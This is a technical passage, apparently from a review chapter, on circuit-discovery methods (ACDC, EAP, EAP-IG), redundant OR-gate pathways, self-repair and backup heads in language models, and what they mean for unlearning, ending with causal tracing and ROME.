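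In this example, the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. Noising replaces a component's activations in the clean run with those from the corrupted run. If the right answer disappears, the component was necessary for it. Denoising does the reverse, and if the right answer returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds only when it receives both words. Noising either the head or the neuron prevents the correct answer. But denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising therefore identifies the neuron but not the head.

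### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned noising into an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole model as a graph of components and edges, and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces the clean activation on each with a corrupted one. It removes an edge permanently if

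$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses.

One test task, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for this task. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

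### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from gradients, edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{EAP}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(s)$$

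where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted activations of $u$, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. Like DEL's score for weights, it multiplies the size of a change by the slope. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

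EAP matched known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its estimates were rough. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching each edge on a task of completing Python documentation. The scores explained only 27% of the variance and were about twice as large as the true effects.

EAP fails completely where the loss is flat, because a zero gradient gives a zero score. This always happens at the clean prompt when the loss is the KL divergence from the original model. The two outputs being compared are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

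Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore turned to integrated gradients, which DEPN uses for neurons, and averaged the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Their method is called EAP-IG:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

Without subscripts, $z$ and $z'$ are the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the clean and corrupted prompts when they enter the model. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as long as EAP.

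A circuit's faithfulness measures how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when every edge outside it carries a corrupted activation. If the whole model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $p$, its faithfulness is $(p-b')/(b-b')$. For example, $b=3$, $b'=-1$ and $p=2.4$ give a faithfulness of 0.85. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes the flat loss as a known failure of EAP, and averaging along the path as the way to reduce it.

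### An OR gate small enough to check by hand

Conmy and colleagues give an OR gate that fits on one line:

$$f(x,y)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, the expression in brackets is −1, so ReLU returns 0 and $f$ is 1. If one input drops to 0, the expression is 0 and $f$ is still 1. $f$ falls to 0 only when both inputs drop to 0.

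Noising either input alone therefore changes nothing, while denoising either input alone raises $f$ from 0 to 1. ACDC's result depends on the order of its tests. If it tests $x$ first, it finds no effect and removes $x$ permanently. With $x$ gone, removing $y$ would take $f$ from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps $y$. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this by building the gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. ACDC kept one head, and HISP, an older method that scores heads by their gradients, kept neither.

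The slope of $f$ with respect to $x$ is 1 when $x+y$ is below 1, and 0 when it is above 1. At the clean point the sum is 2, so EAP scores each input as $(0-1)\times 0=0$. At the corrupted point the slope is 1, so each input scores 1. The scores of the two inputs then add up to 2, although switching both on raises $f$ by only 1.

Integrated gradients averages the slope of $f$ with respect to each input as both inputs move together from 0 to 1. That slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input scores 1/2, and the two scores add up to the whole change in $f$. The table gives the absolute scores.

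| Test | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noising one input | 0 | 0 |
| ACDC, testing $x$ first | removed | kept |
| Gradient at the clean point (EAP) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both inputs moving | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Denoising one input | 1 | 1 |

More copies make the scores smaller. With $n$ inputs that can each keep the gate active, the slope drops to 0 once each input reaches $1/n$, so each input scores $1/n$. If there are 20 copies and the selection cut-off is 0.1, each copy scores 0.05 and the method discards all of them, even though together they account for the whole output. In the five-step approximation, six or more copies all score exactly 0, because the slope is already 0 at the first sample, a fifth of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.

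The scores also depend on which activations change together. DEPN changes only one neuron at a time, so with $y$ fixed at 1, the slope with respect to $x$ is 0 the whole way and $x$ would score 0 instead of 1/2. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit methods, compares two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the inputs once and one that blends the activations of each layer separately. The second version could miss copies in different layers, because a copy in an earlier layer stays on while the later one changes. Blending the inputs scored at least as well in 10 of 11 comparisons, though redundancy is only one possible reason.

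Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Any score can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing if it depends only on the component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone, all measured in the intact model. Suppose the toy has a third input that is also 1 on the clean prompt but has no influence on $f$. Its slope is 0 and removing it changes nothing, so it matches $x$ on all three measurements. No formula that uses only those three numbers can rank $x$ above it.

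### The same gate with weights in front

Weight scores fail at this gate too. Suppose that two earlier signals $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, reach the gate through weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which are also 1:

$$f=1-\text{ReLU}(1-w_1a-w_2b)$$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_1}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } w_1a+w_2b<1\\ 0 & \text{if } w_1a+w_2b>1\end{cases}$$

The sum is 2, so the gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 0. If the forget loss depends on these weights only through $f$, its gradient is also 0 for both. SalUn's, DEL's and WAGLE's scores all contain that gradient as a factor, so all three scores are 0, whatever value WAGLE uses for $\gamma$.

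Updating every weight wouldn't help at first, because a weight with no gradient doesn't move. Suppose a later weight $v$ multiplies the gate's output. The slope of $vf$ with respect to $v$ is $f$, which is 1, so a weight score selects $v$. Unlearning can then shrink $v$ until the answer disappears, but $w_1$ and $w_2$ keep their values, so restoring $v$ would bring the answer back.

In real models, redundancy lowers a component's score but doesn't always reduce it to zero. Many models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so a gradient may be very small without being exactly zero. Backup attention heads also tend to make up for only part of what a missing head contributed, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so noising the main head usually still has a visible effect. Whether a redundant component is still selected depends on the scores of all the other components.

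### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three gates. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are, as in the Nobel Prize example. An OR gate is active if at least one input is. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share to the total. The table shows how much each gate's output changes when its two inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

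| Gate | Formula | Noising one input | Noising both | Denoising one input | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | $\text{ReLU}(x+y)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that noising can recover every edge of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising can recover every edge of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. Most circuit methods use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates in particular.

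By the second corollary, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, because one is enough to keep the gate active. A circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one switches the gate off.

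Chen and colleagues apply the corollaries to three types of method: ACDC, EAP, and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the edges to make the circuit both faithful and small. The table shows how many edges of each gate the methods should recover, and whether the resulting circuit can be fully faithful or complete.

| Patching | Method | AND | OR | ADDER | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
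| Noising | ACDC | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Noising | EAP | all | none | all | no | no |
| Noising | Edge Pruning | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Denoising | ACDC | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Denoising | EAP | none | all | all | no | no |
| Denoising | Edge Pruning | some | all | all | no | yes |

Edge Pruning keeps only one input of a two-input OR gate because the second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which input it keeps depends on the mask's starting values. EAP with noising can do worse and miss every input to the gate, because it scores each edge while all the others are still active. The resulting circuit then doesn't reproduce the behaviour.

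### Running noising and denoising together

To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues add the two objectives together:

$$\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde x)\big)+D\big(p_G(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,p_C(\tilde y\mid\tilde x,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here, $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $y$ and $\tilde y$ are the corresponding outputs, and a separate limit caps the size of the circuit $C$. The first term measures how well the circuit preserves the clean behaviour under noising, and the second is its counterpart for denoising.

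For ACDC, this means adding the two changes in KL divergence before comparing them with $\tau$. For EAP, it means adding the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts. Each input to the toy OR gate then scores $0+1=1$. It would still score 1 if there were 20 copies, so this sum avoids the dilution that affects EAP-IG. Edge Pruning trains two masks separately and averages them, because training on both objectives at once can make their gradients interfere. The combined approach takes roughly twice as much computation as noising alone, and the extra computation doesn't grow with the number of possible combinations.

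Comparing the two circuits is also meant to show each gate's type. Chen and colleagues label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule mislabels them as AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the rule mislabels ADDER edges as OR.

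Chen and colleagues tested this with a noising circuit of 100 edges and denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. The errors were acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so the team uses equal sizes throughout. But the rule can still mislabel inputs. In the toy OR gate, ACDC with noising keeps one input and ACDC with denoising keeps both, so the rule labels one input OR and the other ADDER, although they do exactly the same job.

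### What the combined method found in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues ran all three methods on GPT-2 Small with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The three tasks were Greater-Than, indirect object identification and a grammar task. In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the grammar task, it should complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

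Removing the combined circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which is also the method expected to miss OR gates completely. Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and clearly more faithful for EAP. Denoising alone gave the least faithful circuits.

The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect object task, pairs of noising circuits from Edge Pruning differed on an average of 89.6 more edges than pairs of combined circuits. The gap was 21.8 edges for ACDC and 4.7 for EAP. This fits the theory, since ACDC and Edge Pruning keep an arbitrary input to an OR gate, while EAP tends to keep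 none.

They also looked at which components fed each gate in the indirect object circuit. The inputs to an OR gate almost always did the same job. For example, several induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, fed the same later head. AND gates usually combined components with different jobs. When the researchers removed edges to check the labels, removing one OR edge had little effect, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

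These experiments support the theory, but they cover short, artificial tasks in a single small model, and none involved editing weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits are no more faithful than existing ones. For unlearning, however, completeness is a more relevant measure than faithfulness.

### A faithful circuit can be the wrong one to edit

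When two pathways do the same job, showing one is enough to explain how the model can reach its answer, so researchers who want to explain the model have good reason to prefer a small, faithful circuit. Unlearning, however, has to disable both pathways. A circuit with only one pathway can be perfectly faithful because it still gives the answer, but disabling that circuit in the full model leaves the other pathway to keep the OR gate active. To find out whether a circuit is suitable for unlearning, researchers need to remove it and ask the model the question again.

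AND gates create the opposite problem. Disabling one input is enough to block the answer, but noising finds all the inputs. A method that edits the whole noising circuit therefore changes more weights than necessary, and some of those weights may matter for the retain set. *CLUE*, a 2025 framework, uses the same distinction between AND and OR gates to decide which parts of a model to edit.

A method could also edit the component after an OR gate, which would block both pathways at once. The second corollary omits this option because it considers only the edges that enter a gate. But the edit may also block information that the model should keep, and it would leave both pathways intact, like $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the toy example.

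Researchers may disagree on which circuit to edit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of edges make nearly the same contribution to the output, a task can have two faithful circuits with few edges in common. The theorem assumes this redundancy and doesn't show how often it occurs, but it does mean that a highly faithful circuit may not be the only one.

Denoising would help find the missing pathways, but it needs a suitable corrupted prompt. Researchers can make one for a question about an author by substituting another name, but a chapter of a novel or a biology paper has no obvious counterpart that differs in only one respect. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting activations to zero where no such prompt is available. That is easy for noising, but denoising would then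 have to start from a model with all the relevant activations at zero, which is far from how it normally operates.

Cheng and colleagues also found that circuits can help predict which facts are hard to remove. They compared the circuits for TOFU questions with those for known easy and hard examples, and used the similarity to choose new forget sets. Average effectiveness across four unlearning methods fell from 57.8 on TOFU's usual forget set to 43.7 on the hard one. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to longer pathways that run through later layers, though extra pathways might explain part of it.

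### Why researchers can't test every combination

Removing both inputs to the toy gate at once would reveal it, but GPT-2 Small has too many combinations of edges to test them all. Its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion triples. At a thousand tests per second, the pairs would take six days and the triples about 180 years. Testing only pairs would miss a gate with three redundant inputs, which stays active when any two are removed. The edges have $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subsets, a number with 9,781 digits.

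*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, neither throw was necessary to break it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to the toy OR gate. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and backup heads in language models are an example. Preemption is easier to search for, because researchers can remove the cause they have found and see what takes over. With overdetermination, neither cause stands out, so they don't know where to begin. Mueller suggests using both noising and denoising, or a greedy search over combinations.

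Gong and colleagues use the first idea in conditional co-ablation. A researcher supplies a set of components $S$ that is already known to matter, and the method measures how much the effect of removing another component $u$ grows once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S)-\mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. In the toy example, removing $y$ alone has no effect, but removing it after $x$ takes $f$ from 1 to 0, so $y$ gets a positive score. An input that $f$ ignores still scores 0. The method needs two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, so scoring 141 attention heads in GPT-2 Small takes 284 evaluations. It ranked the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP-IG, which was given no information about $S$,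 reached 0.581. The method can look for the second pathway only after someone has found the first.

How often this matters in large models is uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel components often add to each other's effects, so each can still be detected. Chen and colleagues have since found edges in GPT-2 Small that behave like OR gates, although how the edges are labeled depends on the threshold used in the searches.

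*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against compact backup circuits. The study used EAP-IG to find circuits for whether a word refers to something alive, removed those circuits from four models and ran the search again. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness in any of the models. According to the study, a backup could still be spread over a much larger set of edges. EAP-IG would be a poor tool for finding such a backup, since it divides the score among the copies. The removed circuits may also have included edges downstream of an OR gate, which would have disconnected any surviving pathway from the output.

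## Backup components in trained language models

Trained models may not contain anything like the toy OR gate. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from ablation, in which researchers remove a component and measure how much the answer changes. The answer often changes less than the component's own contribution would suggest, because later components' contributions change too. This effect, called self-repair, can mean that the model has a second route to the answer, but it can also occur when no such route exists.

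### Backup name movers in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. The usual measure of success is the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29.

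Eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensated for much of the loss. Their combined direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Ordinary scores can be used to detect the backups slightly better than chance, because the backups already contribute a little in the intact model. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603, and the best gradient score for the intact model reached 0.665. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Twelve further tests on four kinds of attention head showed an average rank agreement of only 0.12 between conditional co-ablation's scores and the repair each head provided.

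### The Hydra effect and copy suppression

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of encouraging spare copies.

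Replacements produced only part of this 70%. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, and they lowered it less once the ablated layer no longer supported that answer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, this weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the response.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar suppressing effect to particular attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism, called copy suppression, explains 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text.

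On the indirect object task, the head lowers the logit of the correct name because the name movers are predicting it. If researchers remove the name movers, the head has little left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after this ablation. Two suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total rise. The backup name movers, by contrast, had no large negative effect before the ablation and contributed positively after it.

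### Imperfect, noisy and partly a matter of scale

These studies used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

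Part of the effect needed no response from any other head or neuron. Before the output, a step called LayerNorm divides the hidden state by a factor proportional to its size. If that factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so LayerNorm enlarges what is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

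The backup name movers also copied names in ordinary text when nothing was ablated. A backup for one set of prompts can therefore be a main component for another, so disabling it to remove a fact may hurt performance on the retain set.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of repair on the indirect object task. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name. Repair totalled 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from the final normalisation.

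They then compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, repair more than made up for removing 0.5 logits of support. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits, partly because suppression had removed only about 5% of its margin, compared with 25% in the smallest, so the ablation had less suppression to release.

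But the largest model still had backups. In a test that removed 0.85 logits, its margin fell by only 0.58. It fell by 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues prevented the 34 main backup heads from responding. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a single head provided most of the positive response. On this task, then, backups hide less of an ablation's effect in larger models, but they may be harder to find because each one contributes less.

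### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components always respond to an earlier signal in fixed proportion, and that self-repair is this same response rather than a reaction to damage. An ablation reveals the response because it changes the signal. A single ablation cannot test the idea, since one measurement fits both a sudden switch and a linear response, so they changed the signal in steps.

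Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and the analysis used about 500 to 600 pairs that each model judged correctly. In every model, a "core" of one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Ahmad and colleagues set it to

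$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's activation. At $+1$ the neuron keeps its normal activation, at $-1$ it takes its partner's, and at 0 it takes the average of the two, which carries no information about which statement is true. If the two activations are 5 and 1, these doses set the neuron to 5, 1 and 3.

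An ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the researcher does not choose it. In this example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of $-1.5$, which overshoots the partner's activation. If the activations were 5 and 4, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of $-9$. The same ablation can therefore range from mild to extreme depending on the prompt, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

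At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later unit, such as a neuron or a fixed direction in an attention head's output. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose. The contribution $E$ is the amount by which this lowers the margin for the right verdict, so it is negative if the unit was working against that verdict. Between $\lambda=-1$ and $\lambda=1$, they found that

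$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how the contribution depends on the core. The fit uses a separate "own" for true and for false statements, but the same slope for both. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes less to the right verdict when the core's signal is stronger.

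One neuron in Gemma, for example, has a slope of $-0.727$ and an "own" value of $-0.332$ on true statements. Its fitted contribution is $-1.06$ at dose 1, $-0.33$ at dose 0 and $+0.40$ at dose $-1$. The contribution rises by 0.73 between the first two doses because the neuron's opposition to the verdict weakens in proportion to the core's signal. Anyone who compared only those two doses might mistake the rise for compensation.

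### What the dose experiments found

Ahmad and colleagues selected the later units by using the weights alone to find ones that raise or lower words related to truth and falsity. The core could reach 81 of them, and 68 of those (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ among units that don't write such recognisable words.

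They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then tested it at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. At these new doses, the lines explained from 65% of the variance (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama), and a typical error was 9% of the unit's range. This is evidence against an abrupt switch, but it does not show that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Interpolating linearly between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, so the responses are slightly curved. Beyond a dose of $-1$, where many zero ablations fall, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

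The slopes also have some basis in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes its output with the directions each later unit reads. Units that aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things, and swapping in a natural activation may change the size of the hidden state less than an ordinary ablation does.

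Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in GPT-2 Small, using a task and a set of components that other researchers had chosen. They varied the dose of two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven heads followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of these were backup name movers. The suppressing head 10.7 had the steepest slope, $-0.886$, compared with $-0.127$ for the next steepest. Of the other three heads, two had slopes near zero and one, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues added head 10.7 to the core.

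Apart from these ten heads, all the evidence comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token. Nobody has shown that the law holds when a model writes a longer answer or recalls a fact it is supposed to forget.

A negative slope also doesn't always mean that a unit opposes the answer. One direction in Mistral has an average "own" value of 0.302 and a slope of $-0.083$, so its fitted contribution is 0.22 when the core is intact and 0.39 at a dose of $-1$. It is a counterweight by definition, but it supports the right verdict throughout, and more strongly as the core weakens. A smooth, proportional response can therefore still provide a backup. For unlearning, the important question is whether the unit supports the answer after the core has gone.

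### Three causes of a small ablation effect

The formulas in the table show how a duplicate pathway, a dormant backup and standing opposition differ. The main component, $x$, equals 1 in the intact model, and $y$ is the other component. The duplicate pathway is the OR gate from before, with $y=1$. The dormant backup is inactive until $x$ falls below one half. The formula for standing opposition uses an example from Rushing and Nanda in which a later component cancels 70% of the main one.

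The patching score is how much the output falls when a component is set to zero. The gradient score is the component's activation times the slope of the output in the intact model, including any effect through $y$.

| | Duplicate pathway | Dormant backup | Standing opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ | $x+y$ | $x+y$ |
| Value of $y$ | 1 | $\text{ReLU}(1-2x)$ | $-0.7x$ |
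| Output in the intact model | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Output without $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patching score of $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient score of $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Patching score of $y$ | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Gradient score of $y$ | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Output without $x$, with $y$ held at its old value | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

With a duplicate pathway, both scores miss both components, but denoising finds them. With a dormant backup, the gradient score finds $x$ because a small change to $x$ isn't enough to activate $y$, but the patching score misses $x$ because removing it completely does activate $y$. Denoising doesn't reveal the backup either, because it copies activations from the intact model, where $y$ is zero, so there is nothing to restore.

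Weight scores such as SalUn's and WAGLE's also miss a fully dormant backup, since the weights of an inactive ReLU unit have zero gradient. The mask that selects which weights to train never changes, so the backup's weights stay frozen even if it becomes active during training. If training can change only $x$, the output in this example can't fall below 0.5, because lowering $x$ any further activates $y$. Recomputing the scores during training could identify the backup once it is active.

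Standing opposition is less of an obstacle to forgetting. Both scores for $x$ are lower than its direct contribution of 1, but they are still high enough to detect it, and removing $x$ takes the output to 0. The greater danger is that a method mishandles $y$. A ranking by absolute score selects $y$ along with $x$, but disabling $y$ alone would raise the output from 0.3 to 1. Training could also bring the output to 0 by strengthening $y$ while leaving $x$ intact.

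The last row of the table shows how to tell the three apart. Researchers remove $x$ and hold $y$ at its old value, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup name movers. The model still gives the answer if $y$ is a duplicate, stops giving it if $y$ is a dormant backup, and becomes less likely to give it than before if $y$ is standing opposition. Real components can combine these roles, which makes their results less clear-cut. The test also works only if $y$ has already been found.

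### Removing a circuit and searching again

In July 2026, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* deleted a whole circuit and searched again, a method that requires no candidate for $y$. Its prompts came in pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", where it should be a thing.

For each of four models, the study took the smallest circuit it found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits ranged from 1,342 connections in GPT-2 Small to 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B. After they were removed, no new circuit in any model had a faithfulness above 0.0005. When only the 20 highest-ranked connections were deleted, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.056. Ablating other groups of 20 high-ranking connections left a faithfulness of at least 0.58.

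These results are evidence against a strong, compact backup, but not against a backup that is spread over many connections or appears only with different data or a different measure of success.

The test's design could also hide a backup. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which helps prepare information about the verb for later layers. If the main circuit and a backup both depend on that connection, ablating it disables both. The study also ablated the top 20 connections by replacing their activations with those from the opposite prompt, which is a dose of $-1$ in Ahmad and colleagues' terms. A surviving route would have had to outweigh a signal for the wrong kind of noun. Using the midpoint between the two prompts' activations would come closer to removing the original signal without adding the opposite one.

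## Where facts are stored versus where they are read out: fact-lookup unlearning

A language model recalls a fact in roughly two stages. Early layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and later layers extract the piece needed to answer the prompt. If several extraction routes use the same retrieved information, blocking one leaves the fact available through the others. This explanation came from work on model editing, where methods for locating a fact did not seem to help in choosing where to change it.

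### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for stored facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. The clean prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, the researchers keep the same words but add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. They then restore one hidden state at a time. The score for a state is the rise in the probability of the right answer $o$:

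$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. Causal tracing also found a later site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention mattered more.

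Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and they tested this by rewriting some. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. The researchers find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then change the matrix:

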